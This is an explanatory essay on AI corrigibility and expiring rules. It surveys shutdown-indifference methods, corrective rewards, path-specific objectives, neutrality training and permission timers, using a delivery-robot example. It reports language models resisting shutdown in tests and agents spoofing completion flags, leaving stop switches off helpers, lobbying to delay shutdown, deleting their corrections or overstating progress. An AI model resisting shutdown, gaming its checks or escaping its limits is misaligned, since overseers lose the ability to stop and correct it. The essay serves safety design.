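Compensating an agent for obeying a rule does not ensure that the agents it creates will also obey the rule. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this for the rule that a system must shut down when a human tells it to.

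In Carey's model, the system has a faulty reward function one time in ten, and the human relies on shutdown to limit the damage. The designer tries to make the system indifferent by paying it, when it shuts down, as much as it expected to earn by continuing from that point. But the system can also take a route on which nobody can shut it down:

- If that route costs slightly more, the system stays where the human can stop it.
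- If the route earns slightly more, for example because the system can reuse the parts of its shutdown mechanism, the system takes it.

In the second case, the human loses 50 points 5 percent of the time, an average loss of 2.5 points. The human can never gain more than 2 points, so no strategy gives a positive expected result.

Carey points out that a system can also avoid shutdown by removing the parts that carry it out, so the same result applies to the agents the system creates. Suppose the delivery robot sets up a helper and expects 10 points from the helper's work, or 10 points in compensation if someone stops the helper. Setting up the helper takes 1.1 points off the robot's score with a stop switch and 1 point without one. The robot scores 8.9 with the switch and 9 without it, whether or not anyone ever wants to stop the helper, so it leaves the switch out. If the deductions were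 reversed, it would include the switch. The compensation makes up for a shutdown but doesn't reward the robot for keeping shutdown possible.

If a designer makes the system exactly indifferent between avoiding shutdown and allowing it, the system's choice is undefined, much as the maze robot's was. Letting the human break every tie would make the system defer whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved, but cites a more direct requirement from earlier work by Soares and colleagues that a system should gain from building other agents only to the extent that those agents also shut down when told.

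The same problem arises if an operator uses rewards to make the delivery robot indifferent to its own speed limit. Those rewards give the robot no reason to put a speed limiter on its helper, so even a tiny saving is enough reason to leave it off.

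## Rewards that leave the agent indifferent to when the rule ends

An operator who cannot stop a robot from setting its own completion flag can still try to remove what the robot gains by setting it. Most methods for this come from research on how to switch off an AI system that would get more reward by staying on.

### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that pursues an ordinary goal until its programmers press a shutdown button, after which its reward depends on shutting down. They want the agent to obey the button, to have no reason to prevent or cause a press, to build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its ordinary goal.

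The reward for shutting down is difficult to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on. If shutting down earns it 4 points, it will give up as many as 3 points to lower the chance of a button press by 50 percentage points. If shutting down earns it 16, it will give up just as many to raise the chance by the same amount. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that would score more by being shut down, but cannot reach the button, might do harm so that its programmers press it.

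An expiring rule has the same structure, with the flag in place of the button. When the flag goes up, the most the delivery robot can earn changes from V_bound, with the speed limit, to V_free, without it. V_free is usually higher, so the main danger is that the robot will cause the flag to go up. But while programmers want to decide for themselves when to press a shutdown button, the operator wants the robot to make the flag go up, as long as it does so by delivering the parcel.

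Language models have resisted shutdown in tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and were told partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the models had been told to finish the problems, and that other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance seems to have come from a goal of completing the task rather than a goal of being free of a rule.

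An operator could penalize the robot for spoofing, but Soares and colleagues object to this kind of penalty because the agent still gains from the forbidden result, and so has a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for a way around the penalty.

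### Charging the robot for its freedom

A corrective reward is a payment or charge at the moment the rules change, set so that the agent neither gains nor loses by the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke define it for an agent whose reward function switches from R to R′:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected to earn from that moment on if R had stayed in force. V(R′) is what the agent's own policy will earn under R′. The agent therefore receives the value it loses from R minus the value it gains from R′.

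Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, until the change, this agent's best policy is one that would be best if R lasted to the end. After the change, its best policy is whatever is best under R′. For the wristband robot, the correction cancels the later profit from extra wristbands, so the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults.

With an expiring constraint, the old value is V_bound and the new value is V_free. The corrective reward is then −G, so the operator takes back exactly the gain from expiry. If n steps remain when the delivery robot's flag goes up, the correction is 2n − 3n = −n. This is the deduction of 1 point per remaining step considered earlier. With it, honest delivery and never finishing are worth 40 points each, and immediate spoofing is worth 36. The 4-point difference is the expected penalty for a false confirmation.

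Once the limit ends, the robot behaves as it would have without the correction. By then the penalty has already been deducted from its reward, so it still uses its freedom fully, for example by racing through the schoolyard.

### When the agent can influence the time

The theorem assumes that the change comes at a fixed time, but the robot can set its flag early. Suppose the operator expects a delivery to take 10 steps and so sets a fixed charge of 10 points. Honest delivery then scores 40 and immediate spoofing scores 46, so spoofing keeps its full 6-point advantage.

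The charge has to depend on the situation when the flag goes up. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many actions to take needs a separate correction term for each partial history. With such a charge, a robot whose flag has just gone up expects V_free − G from then on. That equals V_bound, which is what it would have expected if the limit had stayed. This holds at every step, so the robot gains nothing by making the flag go up earlier or later.

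How the operator calculates the old value also matters. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, when someone presses the button, the agent receives the average it would have expected in cases where nobody pressed it. In their example, a coin toss earns the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average for unpressed cases is then 10, so the agent receives 10 after tails as well. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

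*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) avoids the problem by calculating both values from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed. After tails, the agent receives only what it could still have earned after tails. Holtman simulated a similar gamble in which winning doubled a factory's output for one step, while losing cut that output to zero and pressed the button. An agent with the older correction gambled even when its chance of winning was 30 percent. With the new correction, the agent gambled when its chance was above 50 percent, was indifferent at 50, and declined below that.

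Holtman's main simulation covers 25 steps of a car factory's operation. The agent can build ten cars a step and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public presses a button, and the agent then loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. The agent can also give up one car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried, but it never lobbied once the correction was added.

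Holtman also tried to balance the rewards by hand, by changing the reward for an electric car after the button press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. It did not lobby at 2 points, but a designer would have to find that figure before starting the agent. With the correction, the agent calculates the balance itself.

These simulations support the calculation for a robot that can influence its own flag. But they do not show whether a trained agent would respond to a corrective reward in the same way, because the simulated agent is not trained and predicts its small world perfectly.

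Indifference can also make an agent plan badly. Because Holtman's agent acted as though the press would never come, it spent the last step before the press improving a petrol production line it never used. Similarly, the delivery robot would not save battery power for a fast trip home, even if it knew it was about to deliver the parcel.

### A separate reason to finish

The correction also removes the robot's incentive to deliver, so the operator has to reward delivery separately. If the flag earns the robot 5 points, the totals are the same as under a permanent speed limit: 45 for honest delivery, 41 for immediate spoofing and 40 for never finishing. The robot no longer has an incentive to escape the rule, but it still has one to claim credit, so when it faces a locked gate it gains a point by spoofing the flag.

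The operator can remove that motive too by awarding the 5 points only when the recipient confirms the delivery. A false report then scores 36, which is worse than never finishing. The speed limiter depends on a check made as soon as the robot leaves the door, but the points can wait until the recipient comes home, so the check for them can be slower and more careful. If the robot can also forge the recipient's confirmation, the motive returns.

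### How accurate the charge must be

The operator may not know exactly how much the robot gains from its freedom. The next table shows the robot's total for different charges, again with 5 points for the flag and an expected penalty of 4 for spoofing. In the last column, the robot drives around at walking pace and delivers only at the end.

| Charge per remaining step | Spoof at once | Deliver at step 10 | Deliver at step 20 |
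|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 47 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 41 | 45 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 40 | 45 |

The robot spoofs if the charge is too low and stalls if it is too high. A charge of exactly 1 point gives it no reason to deliver promptly. A charge of 0.8 points works better because the robot gains a little by delivering early, while the penalty for false confirmations still outweighs the gain from spoofing.

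That margin exists only because spoofing carries a 4-point penalty. Without the penalty, any charge below 1 would favour spoofing, and any charge above 1 would favour stalling. Soares and colleagues observe the same thing about the shutdown button. A rough balance may be enough if manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but the balance has to be more exact as that loss shrinks.

Operators will rarely have figures as simple as the robot's. *Utility indifference*, a reference article on the shutdown problem, explains that a designer cannot balance two goals in advance by scaling them, because nobody can foresee the best policies the AI will find for each. The balance can also shift during operation. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown but then wins the lottery and has much more to lose. If a coding agent gains internet access when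 its tests pass, the operator would have to estimate what that access is worth for all the agent's later work.

The agent may also be able to influence the estimate. Holtman found a case of this and named it virtual self-sabotage. The correction subtracts the reward the agent would get after the press, and Holtman's formula calculates this by imagining an agent that has only the after-press reward function. The real agent's reward function also contains the correction and the rules from before the press. A device that could read the reward function could cut electric car production only in the imagined case, which would lower the amount subtracted without affecting the real factory. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to get the extra reward sooner. Holtman's improved formula keeps the real agent's reward function throughout the calculation,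 so the device has no difference to detect.

### Letting a default policy set the time

An operator can tie the end of the rule to something the agent's choices do not affect, instead of penalizing the flag. Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual depends on whether an event would have happened if the agent had always followed a fixed default policy.

The default policy for the wristband robot is to check every guest's ID. Under that policy, adults would get wristbands and teenagers would not. The reward for serving a drink therefore depends on the guest's age, whatever the robot did at the entrance. The best policy is to give wristbands and drinks only to guests who are probably adults. The robot does not have to follow the default policy, which would make it lose a point for every check.

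For the delivery robot, the default policy might be to drive the usual route at walking pace and report truthfully. If that would take 10 steps, the speed limit ends after 10 steps whatever the robot does. Immediate spoofing scores 46, while honest delivery and never finishing both score 50, so the operator again needs a separate reward for delivery.

The method requires a default policy that the operator trusts and a model that can predict that policy's results, including whether the robot would have found the gate locked. The rule's end also does not depend on what the robot actually does, so a slow robot may still be carrying the parcel when the limit lifts.

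Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that this is unsuitable when people want the actual event to control the agent, so they propose a causal counterfactual for such cases, which uses events the agent cannot influence. In the concert example, serving a drink affects the robot's reward only if a human happens to check the guest's ID, which occurs 1 percent of the time. The robot then gains a point if the guest is an adult and loses a point otherwise. It has no reason to hand out extra wristbands, but it still obeys a human who adds or removes one.

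### Ignoring effects that run through the flag

The causal diagrams described earlier trace the incentive along a path from the robot's policy, through the flag, to the robot's points, which suggests another way to remove the incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving the world as it is and training the agent to ignore its own influence along such a path.

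They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to influence deliberately with bad results. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer marks the delicate part, here the flag.
2. A model predicts how that part would develop if the agent took a default action or followed a default policy.
3. The agent evaluates each possible action as if the delicate part would develop in that way, whatever it does.

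Suppose the flag stays down by default. The robot then values an immediate false report at 40 − 4 = 36 points, as long as the false message, not the flag, triggers the penalty. It values both honest delivery and never finishing at 40. These totals are the same as with the corrective reward, but the operator does not have to estimate V_free. A delivery payment triggered by the flag would also drop out of the calculation, which removes the motive to spoof for credit. The operator therefore has to base the payment on something else, such as the recipient's confirmation.

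Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, but an agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way. If a random action makes this second agent push the person in, it then takes the short way. A delivery robot trained like this would not try to raise its flag, but would speed up once the flag was up.

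The method removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part, but the agent can still affect it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate part is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to do so harmfully as a side effect. Their second experiment breaks this assumption by simulating an article recommendation service whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

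A completion flag can also be unstable. For example, a coding agent might copy a configuration file that fakes test passes only because it looks useful. The operator also needs a reliable model, because experiments alone cannot generally measure these path-specific effects over several steps.

### Having no preference about the length of a run

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a ten-step run that earns more to one that earns less, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step one. They argue that this should stop the agent from spending resources to change when it shuts down.

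To train such agents, the researchers have them repeat a task and reduce the reward for any run length that an agent has already chosen. The agent cannot tell which repetition it is in, so it does best by choosing lengths at random and earning as much as it can within each. The researchers measure the result in two ways. If p_l is the probability of a run of length l,

Neutrality = −Σ p_l log₂ p_l

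With two possible lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the amount the agent collects as a share of the maximum possible for the run's length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

Simple agents in grid worlds learned to score well on both measures. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models. In a new setting, the language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training changed their behaviour as follows:

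| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | From 0.62 to 0.30 | From 59% to 1% |
| Llama | From 0.42 to 0.23 | From 53% to 0% |

The training clearly carried over to an unfamiliar situation, but both models still had a substantial chance of paying to influence shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this indifference can greatly reduce what an agent collects. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a longer one. An ordinary agent chooses the longer run. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. Its Usefulness is still 1, because it collects as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

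Neutrality could help with agents that end an episode to escape further penalties, because they would no longer give up reward to shorten it. A designer could extend it to expiring rules by having the agent compare only runs in which the flag goes up at the same step. But an agent with no preference between two endings may choose the bad one. If a robot can drive into a ditch at step 1 or deliver the parcel at step 10, and chooses between them at random, it ends up in the ditch half the time. Similarly, a robot that has no preference about when its flag goes up should not give up reward to spoof it, but might spoof it if doing so loses no reward.

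### Preserving the correction and the flag

A corrective reward works only as long as it remains part of the agent's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new value, which should make the correction more stable and probably keep the agent's behaviour as intended. For the delivery robot, this means subtracting slightly less than 1 point per remaining step.

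Soares and colleagues prove a related result about shutdown. Their indifferent agent will not give up any reward, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down properly. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If leaving out the stop function saves a moment's work, the agent leaves it out, even if the machinery would then cause a disaster after the shutdown button was pressed. The correction compensates the agent for that loss in advance, so the loss does not affect its choice. An indifferent robot can leave the speed limiter off a helper for the same reason. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore requires the AI to prefer preserving the switch and its behaviour, as well as being indifferent to the press.

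Holtman replies that part of the negative result comes from how Soares and colleagues model the agent. They place the reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world and has the agent judge future versions of itself by its current rewards. In the simulations, this agent refused changes that would have led it to make choices different from those its current rewards favor, including changes to the rewards that would apply only after the press.

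The agent would still give up its correction if offered enough in return. In one simulation, a visitor offered it free petrol cars if it deleted the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began lobbying to delay the button press. When Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for changing the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. With a larger penalty, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting against very unlikely accidents, and anyone could extort it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was not very credible.

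Holtman proves that the corrected agent behaves as intended before and after the button is pressed, provided it can always keep its reward function intact. The proof for the simpler formula also assumes that the rest of the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent has, which rules out virtual self-sabotage. Neither proof shows that the agent will protect the button. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by as little as 1 percent. If doing so didn't change production, the agent was indifferent, and if it raised production by 1 percent, the agent pressed or disabled the button.

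Holtman therefore recommends making the button physically hard to interfere with. In one design, a remote centre regularly sends signed messages that allow the agent to continue under its current rewards, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. To fake the messages, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

The delivery robot's flag needs similar protection. A robot with a perfectly accurate correction neither gains nor loses by reporting a door scanner that accepts every parcel, so it won't report the fault if doing so takes any effort.

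## Rules that outlast the task and permissions that lapse

The operator has to know how valuable a robot's freedom is to set the right penalty for it. An operator who doesn't know can leave the rewards alone and change the rule instead, starting with what counts as finishing the task.

### Arriving slowly enough to stop

In the earlier parking example, reach-avoid control counted a car as successful once it entered the bay at 20 metres per second, even though it then hit the wall at the far end. One fix is to count an arrival as successful only if the car can stay clear of the wall forever afterwards.

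A car that brakes steadily from speed v at deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/2a. If the car is x metres along the road and the wall stands at 100 metres, the car can stop in time only if

x + v²/2a ≤ 100

At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this allows at most 10 metres per second at the entrance to the bay, 90 metres along, and about 7 in the middle. A car doing 20 has to start braking by the 60-metre mark.

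The states that satisfy the inequality form an invariant set. Under full braking, each metre the car moves forward shortens its braking distance by a metre, so the sum on the left stays the same, and once the car has stopped, nothing changes. A car that starts inside the set therefore never has to leave it. The larger set of all states short of the wall is not invariant, because a car doing 20 at the 95-metre mark will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

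The designer can keep the reach-avoid calculation and change only its target margin, replacing l(s) with the larger of l(s) and x + v²/2a − 100. A car that stops in the middle of the bay still gets −5, but one that holds its speed of 20 now gets a positive payoff, which counts as failure.

Even so, a test at the moment of arrival establishes only that the car can stop. If the rule then ends, the car need not do so:

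| Run | Reach and avoid | Arrive able to stay safe | Reach, avoid and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at 20 m/s and hits the wall | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Enters at 8 m/s, then accelerates into the wall | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Enters at 8 m/s, stops in the bay and remains there | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last column shows the stabilize-avoid task that Li and colleagues describe. It suits a parked car but not a delivery robot, which has to leave the door for its next job. The robot needs a rule that continues to apply after the delivery without requiring it to stay at the door.

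An arrival test does little to enforce the robot's speed limit. A robot that is within the limit can stay within it forever by driving slowly, and it speeds up after the delivery only because that earns more. Invariant sets protect against harm that is already under way when the flag is raised, such as harm from a car's momentum. Similarly, in the chilled medicine example, an operator could refuse the handoff unless the medicine will stay cold for the stair robot's five steps. The delivery robot would then have to run its cooler right up to the handoff.

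### Plans that end just before the crash

Robots that use model predictive control face a version of this problem in every plan they make. Such a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Its safety constraints cover only the planned steps, so in effect they expire at the end of each plan. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 35 metres from a wall and plans one second ahead. It finds no collision in the next 20 metres, but it needs 40 metres to stop, so it is already too close to the wall to brake in time.

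A terminal constraint closes the gap by requiring the last state of every plan to lie in an invariant set. That set is hard to compute for an unfamiliar room full of moving obstacles. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, computes it with neural networks trained in advance on solved examples. Some of them start from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and learn only how much to subtract for the robot's motion. For a car heading straight at a wall, the right amount is the braking distance, v²/2a.

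Because the learned amount is never negative, even a badly wrong estimate can't put a known obstacle inside the region marked safe. But a wrong estimate can still mark a car as safe when the car is going too fast to stop. If the network subtracts 25 metres where it should subtract 40, it will mark a car 30 metres from the wall as safe. In simulations and in tests on real ground and flying robots, Derajić found fewer collisions with the learned method than with purely geometric or hand-designed ones, especially when the robots planned only a short way ahead or the obstacles moved.

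All such sets depend on the model used to compute them. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop after entering the bay at 10 metres per second, but it has only 10. A designer who is unsure of the brakes should use the worst plausible value, which makes the car arrive more slowly even on dry days.

### Keeping the limit on after the flag

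If a robot speeds because it gains points by doing so, the operator could keep the speed limit in force for a period after the flag goes up. The table applies this to the earlier 20-step example, where delivery takes 10 steps and the expected penalty for a false confirmation is 4 points. The robot's only reason to spoof a confirmation is still to escape the limit.

| Steps the limit stays on after the flag | Deliver honestly | Spoof at once |
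|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 56 |
| 5 | 45 | 51 |
| 10 | 40 | 46 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 40 | 39 |

For the first ten steps, the extra period does not discourage spoofing. It delays the robot's freedom to drive fast by the same amount whether the flag is true or false, so spoofing keeps its 6-point advantage. After that, the advantage shrinks because the honest robot has no free steps left to lose. The limit has to last 17 of the 20 steps before spoofing becomes the worse choice, and with a limit that long, an honest robot never gets to drive fast.

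A robot with more time can wait longer for the limit to end, and it loses nothing by waiting because it still earns its usual 2 points a step. On a shift of 100 steps with the same penalty, the limit would have to continue for 97 steps after the task is done.

Impatience helps the operator somewhat. Suppose the limit would otherwise last for ever, and that its end is worth G points to the agent at the moment it comes. If the agent discounts later reward by a factor γ per step, a delay of m steps reduces that value to γᵐG, and the condition for a profitable act becomes

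pγᵐG > k

If a false report is certain to set the flag, loses the agent 4 points and brings freedom worth 20, the delay must reduce the value of that freedom to less than a fifth to deter the agent. That takes 16 steps for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, 161 steps at 0.99 and 1,609 at 0.999. An agent that does not discount will wait through any finite delay if the freedom at the end is still worth 20 points.

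The period becomes much more useful if someone checks the delivery while it runs. Suppose the operator has a 20 percent chance at each step of discovering a false confirmation, and keeps the limit on for the rest of the shift if that happens. With a two-step period, a false confirmation goes undiscovered 64 percent of the time, and immediate spoofing earns about 47.5 points on average, compared with 48 for honest delivery. Without checks, the period needed 17 steps to achieve this. If the operator also holds back the delivery fee until the period ends, the same checks reduce the incentive to spoof for credit.

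A delay counted from the flag also starts early when the flag goes up early. Suppose children leave the schoolyard at step 16. A limit that lasts until six steps after the flag signals delivery protects them from a robot that delivers at step 10, but a robot that spoofs its flag at the start is free at step 6. A limit that ends at step 16 regardless of the flag protects them from both robots, because neither can change the time.

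### Charging for what the agent leaves behind

Some harm outlasts any reasonable waiting period. The robot might leave a crate on a wheelchair ramp, where it will be in the way until someone moves it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose giving the agent a bonus for the tasks it would still be able to do after finishing the present one. In a simple form, the bonus for ending in state s is

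β × Σ F(i) V_i(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, V_i(s) measures how well the agent could do that task starting from s, and β is the weight the designer gives to the future.

Suppose there are four equally likely next tasks, one of which needs the ramp, and V is 1 for a task the robot could do and 0 for one it couldn't. Leaving the crate on the ramp saves the robot 2 points of effort. If β is 10, blocking the ramp cuts the bonus from 10 to 7.5, so the robot puts the crate somewhere else. If β is 4, blocking the ramp cuts the bonus by only 1 point, so the robot leaves the crate there. The bonus uses the robot's own abilities as a proxy for other people's, so a designer who cares about wheelchair users has to include a task that requires a clear ramp, even if no customer would ever order it.

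This kind of bonus can make an agent interfere with other people's actions. If builders are about to close the ramp, the robot has a reason to stop them, because the closure would remove one of its future tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues therefore compare the agent's position with the one it would have reached by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and give no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the outcome of every action is certain. In small grid worlds, their method avoided side effects better than a penalty for irreversible actions.

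The comparison with a baseline also matters for an expiring speed limit. V is normally higher when tasks take less time, so a robot can raise it by escaping its limit. Suppose the next trip takes 30 steps at walking pace and 20 at full speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, V is about 0.74 for the slow trip and 0.82 for the fast one. If β is 10, the bonus alone gives the robot almost 0.8 points for raising its flag. Under the baseline method, the robot gets credit for a future task only once both it and an imaginary robot starting from the baseline state could have finished. If the imaginary robot is still under the limit, the extra 0.8 points disappear.

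The bonus is based on the state the agent leaves behind, so it does not account for harm that leaves no trace there. For example, frightening a pedestrian does not make any delivery harder. The bonus also does not restrain a robot that races through the schoolyard after the final valuation.

### Permissions that run out

Under its speed limit, the robot is free to act unless a rule applies. A designer can reverse this default by letting the agent act only while it holds a permission that lapses unless someone renews it.

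The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, has the assistant and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy" for long tasks. The scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must ask the user. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant proposes a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the reservations. A recorded scope might list the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it.

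Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey later changes to it, including instructions to stop. Otherwise, an assistant whose time was running out could hand the remaining work to a sub-agent with a later deadline.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), compares the new version with the one from August and describes a new principle that no user or developer can override. It requires models to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and to obey instructions to pause or stop a task. The report does not mention the shutdown timer, so it is unclear whether the timer survived the revision. Mowshowitz (2026),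 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points to a new note that models should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which partly overlaps with the rule for sub-agents.

A duty to obey stop instructions cannot replace a timer, because someone has to notice a problem before giving the instruction. A timer stops an agent even if everyone has forgotten about it.

### Stalling and hurrying

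A permission that ends with the task gives the agent a reason to avoid finishing. Suppose the delivery robot carries urgent medicine and may drive fast until it delivers. It now earns 3 points a step before the flag goes up and 2 afterwards. It earns 50 points if it delivers at step 10 and 60 if it never delivers. The robot might therefore deliver the medicine without reporting it. It no longer has a reason to spoof the flag, because doing so would only lose it points.

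A reward for delivery does not solve this, however large it is, because the robot can drive around until step 20, deliver then, and collect both the reward and the extra 10 points. A timer that ends the permission at step 10, whether or not the robot has delivered, removes those 10 points. The operator still has to give the robot a reason to be prompt, such as a reward that falls with time, but that reason no longer has to outweigh a gain from delay.

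Timers give agents a reason to hurry, though. Suppose a careful job takes a coding agent 12 steps, including 3 steps of checking, and that each step costs it 1 point. Skipping the check loses it 5 points on average, so with no deadline it does the check. Now let the permission lapse after 10 steps, with a four-step wait for renewal:

- The careful agent takes 16 steps, because it has to stop and wait before the last two.
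- The hasty agent skips the check and finishes in 9.

Skipping the check now saves 7 points instead of 3, which is more than the 5 it loses, so the deadline has made the agent less careful. If the agent can request renewal at step 6 and keep working while it waits, the saving falls back to 3 and the check is once again worth doing.

The agent may also try to influence the renewal, for example by overstating its progress. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue aims of their own, such as evading shutdown or accumulating resources, but a model that has no aim beyond finishing its assigned task can still have a reason to get more time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the document that contains this rule.

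A permission can also run out at a dangerous moment. A robot that stops when its timer expires might be halfway across a road, and an agent moving customer records between databases might leave them split between the two. The agent needs enough time to reach a safe stopping point. If moving the records or putting them back takes 20 minutes, it should not start with 5 minutes left on its permission. OpenAI asks for related precautions before irreversible actions, in case the system shuts down abruptly. These include backing up data, doing a trial run and writing down how to reverse what the agent has done.

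### What the extra caution costs

Rules that outlast the task also restrict harmless work. The robot loses 1 point for each step the speed limit stays in force after an honest delivery. The two-step period with checks lowers its total from 50 to 48, and the 17-step period without checks lowers it to 40, the same as a permanent limit. For a coding agent, a lasting rule may do more than slow down the work, as with a plan mode that never ended.

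Permissions that lapse avoid this if people are willing to renew them, but people can stop paying attention to what they renew. OpenAI warns that users who must keep confirming trivial actions because the scope is too narrow could learn to approve everything automatically, though it gives no measurements. Shorter timers also leave less time to consider each approval. If an agent works for eight hours and its user can spend 24 minutes on approvals, an hourly timer leaves 3 minutes for each of 8 approvals, while a ten-minute timer leaves 30 seconds for each of 48.

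An approval given without reading the request gives little more protection than the agent's own word. The agent's chance of getting its freedom by asking, p in the inequality pG > k, is then close to 1 whatever state the work is in. A shorter timer can therefore make a permission less safe if the more frequent requests lead the user to stop reading them, even though it gives the user more chances to refuse.

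OpenAI advises settling the most important uncertainties at the start and avoiding unnecessary questions later. An operator could make approvals expire sooner for actions that could do more damage. Reading public documents might need one approval a day, while permission to delete files might last for a single command. Renewal requests could list only what has changed since the last approval, so that the user has less to read.

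### When expiry does no harm

Much of this machinery is unnecessary if the rule expires when its purpose does. Suppose the robot's speed limit lapses once it is inside its depot and a sensor confirms that the door has closed. The robot still gains by getting there sooner if it can earn something by moving fast inside. But it has to make the whole journey at walking pace, and once the door is shut there are no pedestrians to hit. The gain gives it a reason to take a shorter route home, and the operator has no reason to object unless that route brings some other danger.

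A fixed end time is also harmless if the danger is sure to have passed by then. Suppose a gardener's robot must keep out of a greenhouse for 12 hours after spraying, and the spray always clears within that time. The robot can't shorten the wait, and it does no damage by going in afterwards. The same rule is unsafe if the spray sometimes lingers for 15 hours, even though nobody has an incentive to manipulate it.

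A safety rule can also expire harmlessly when the agent switches off for good, unless the agent has left something running, such as a faster helper on the pavement.
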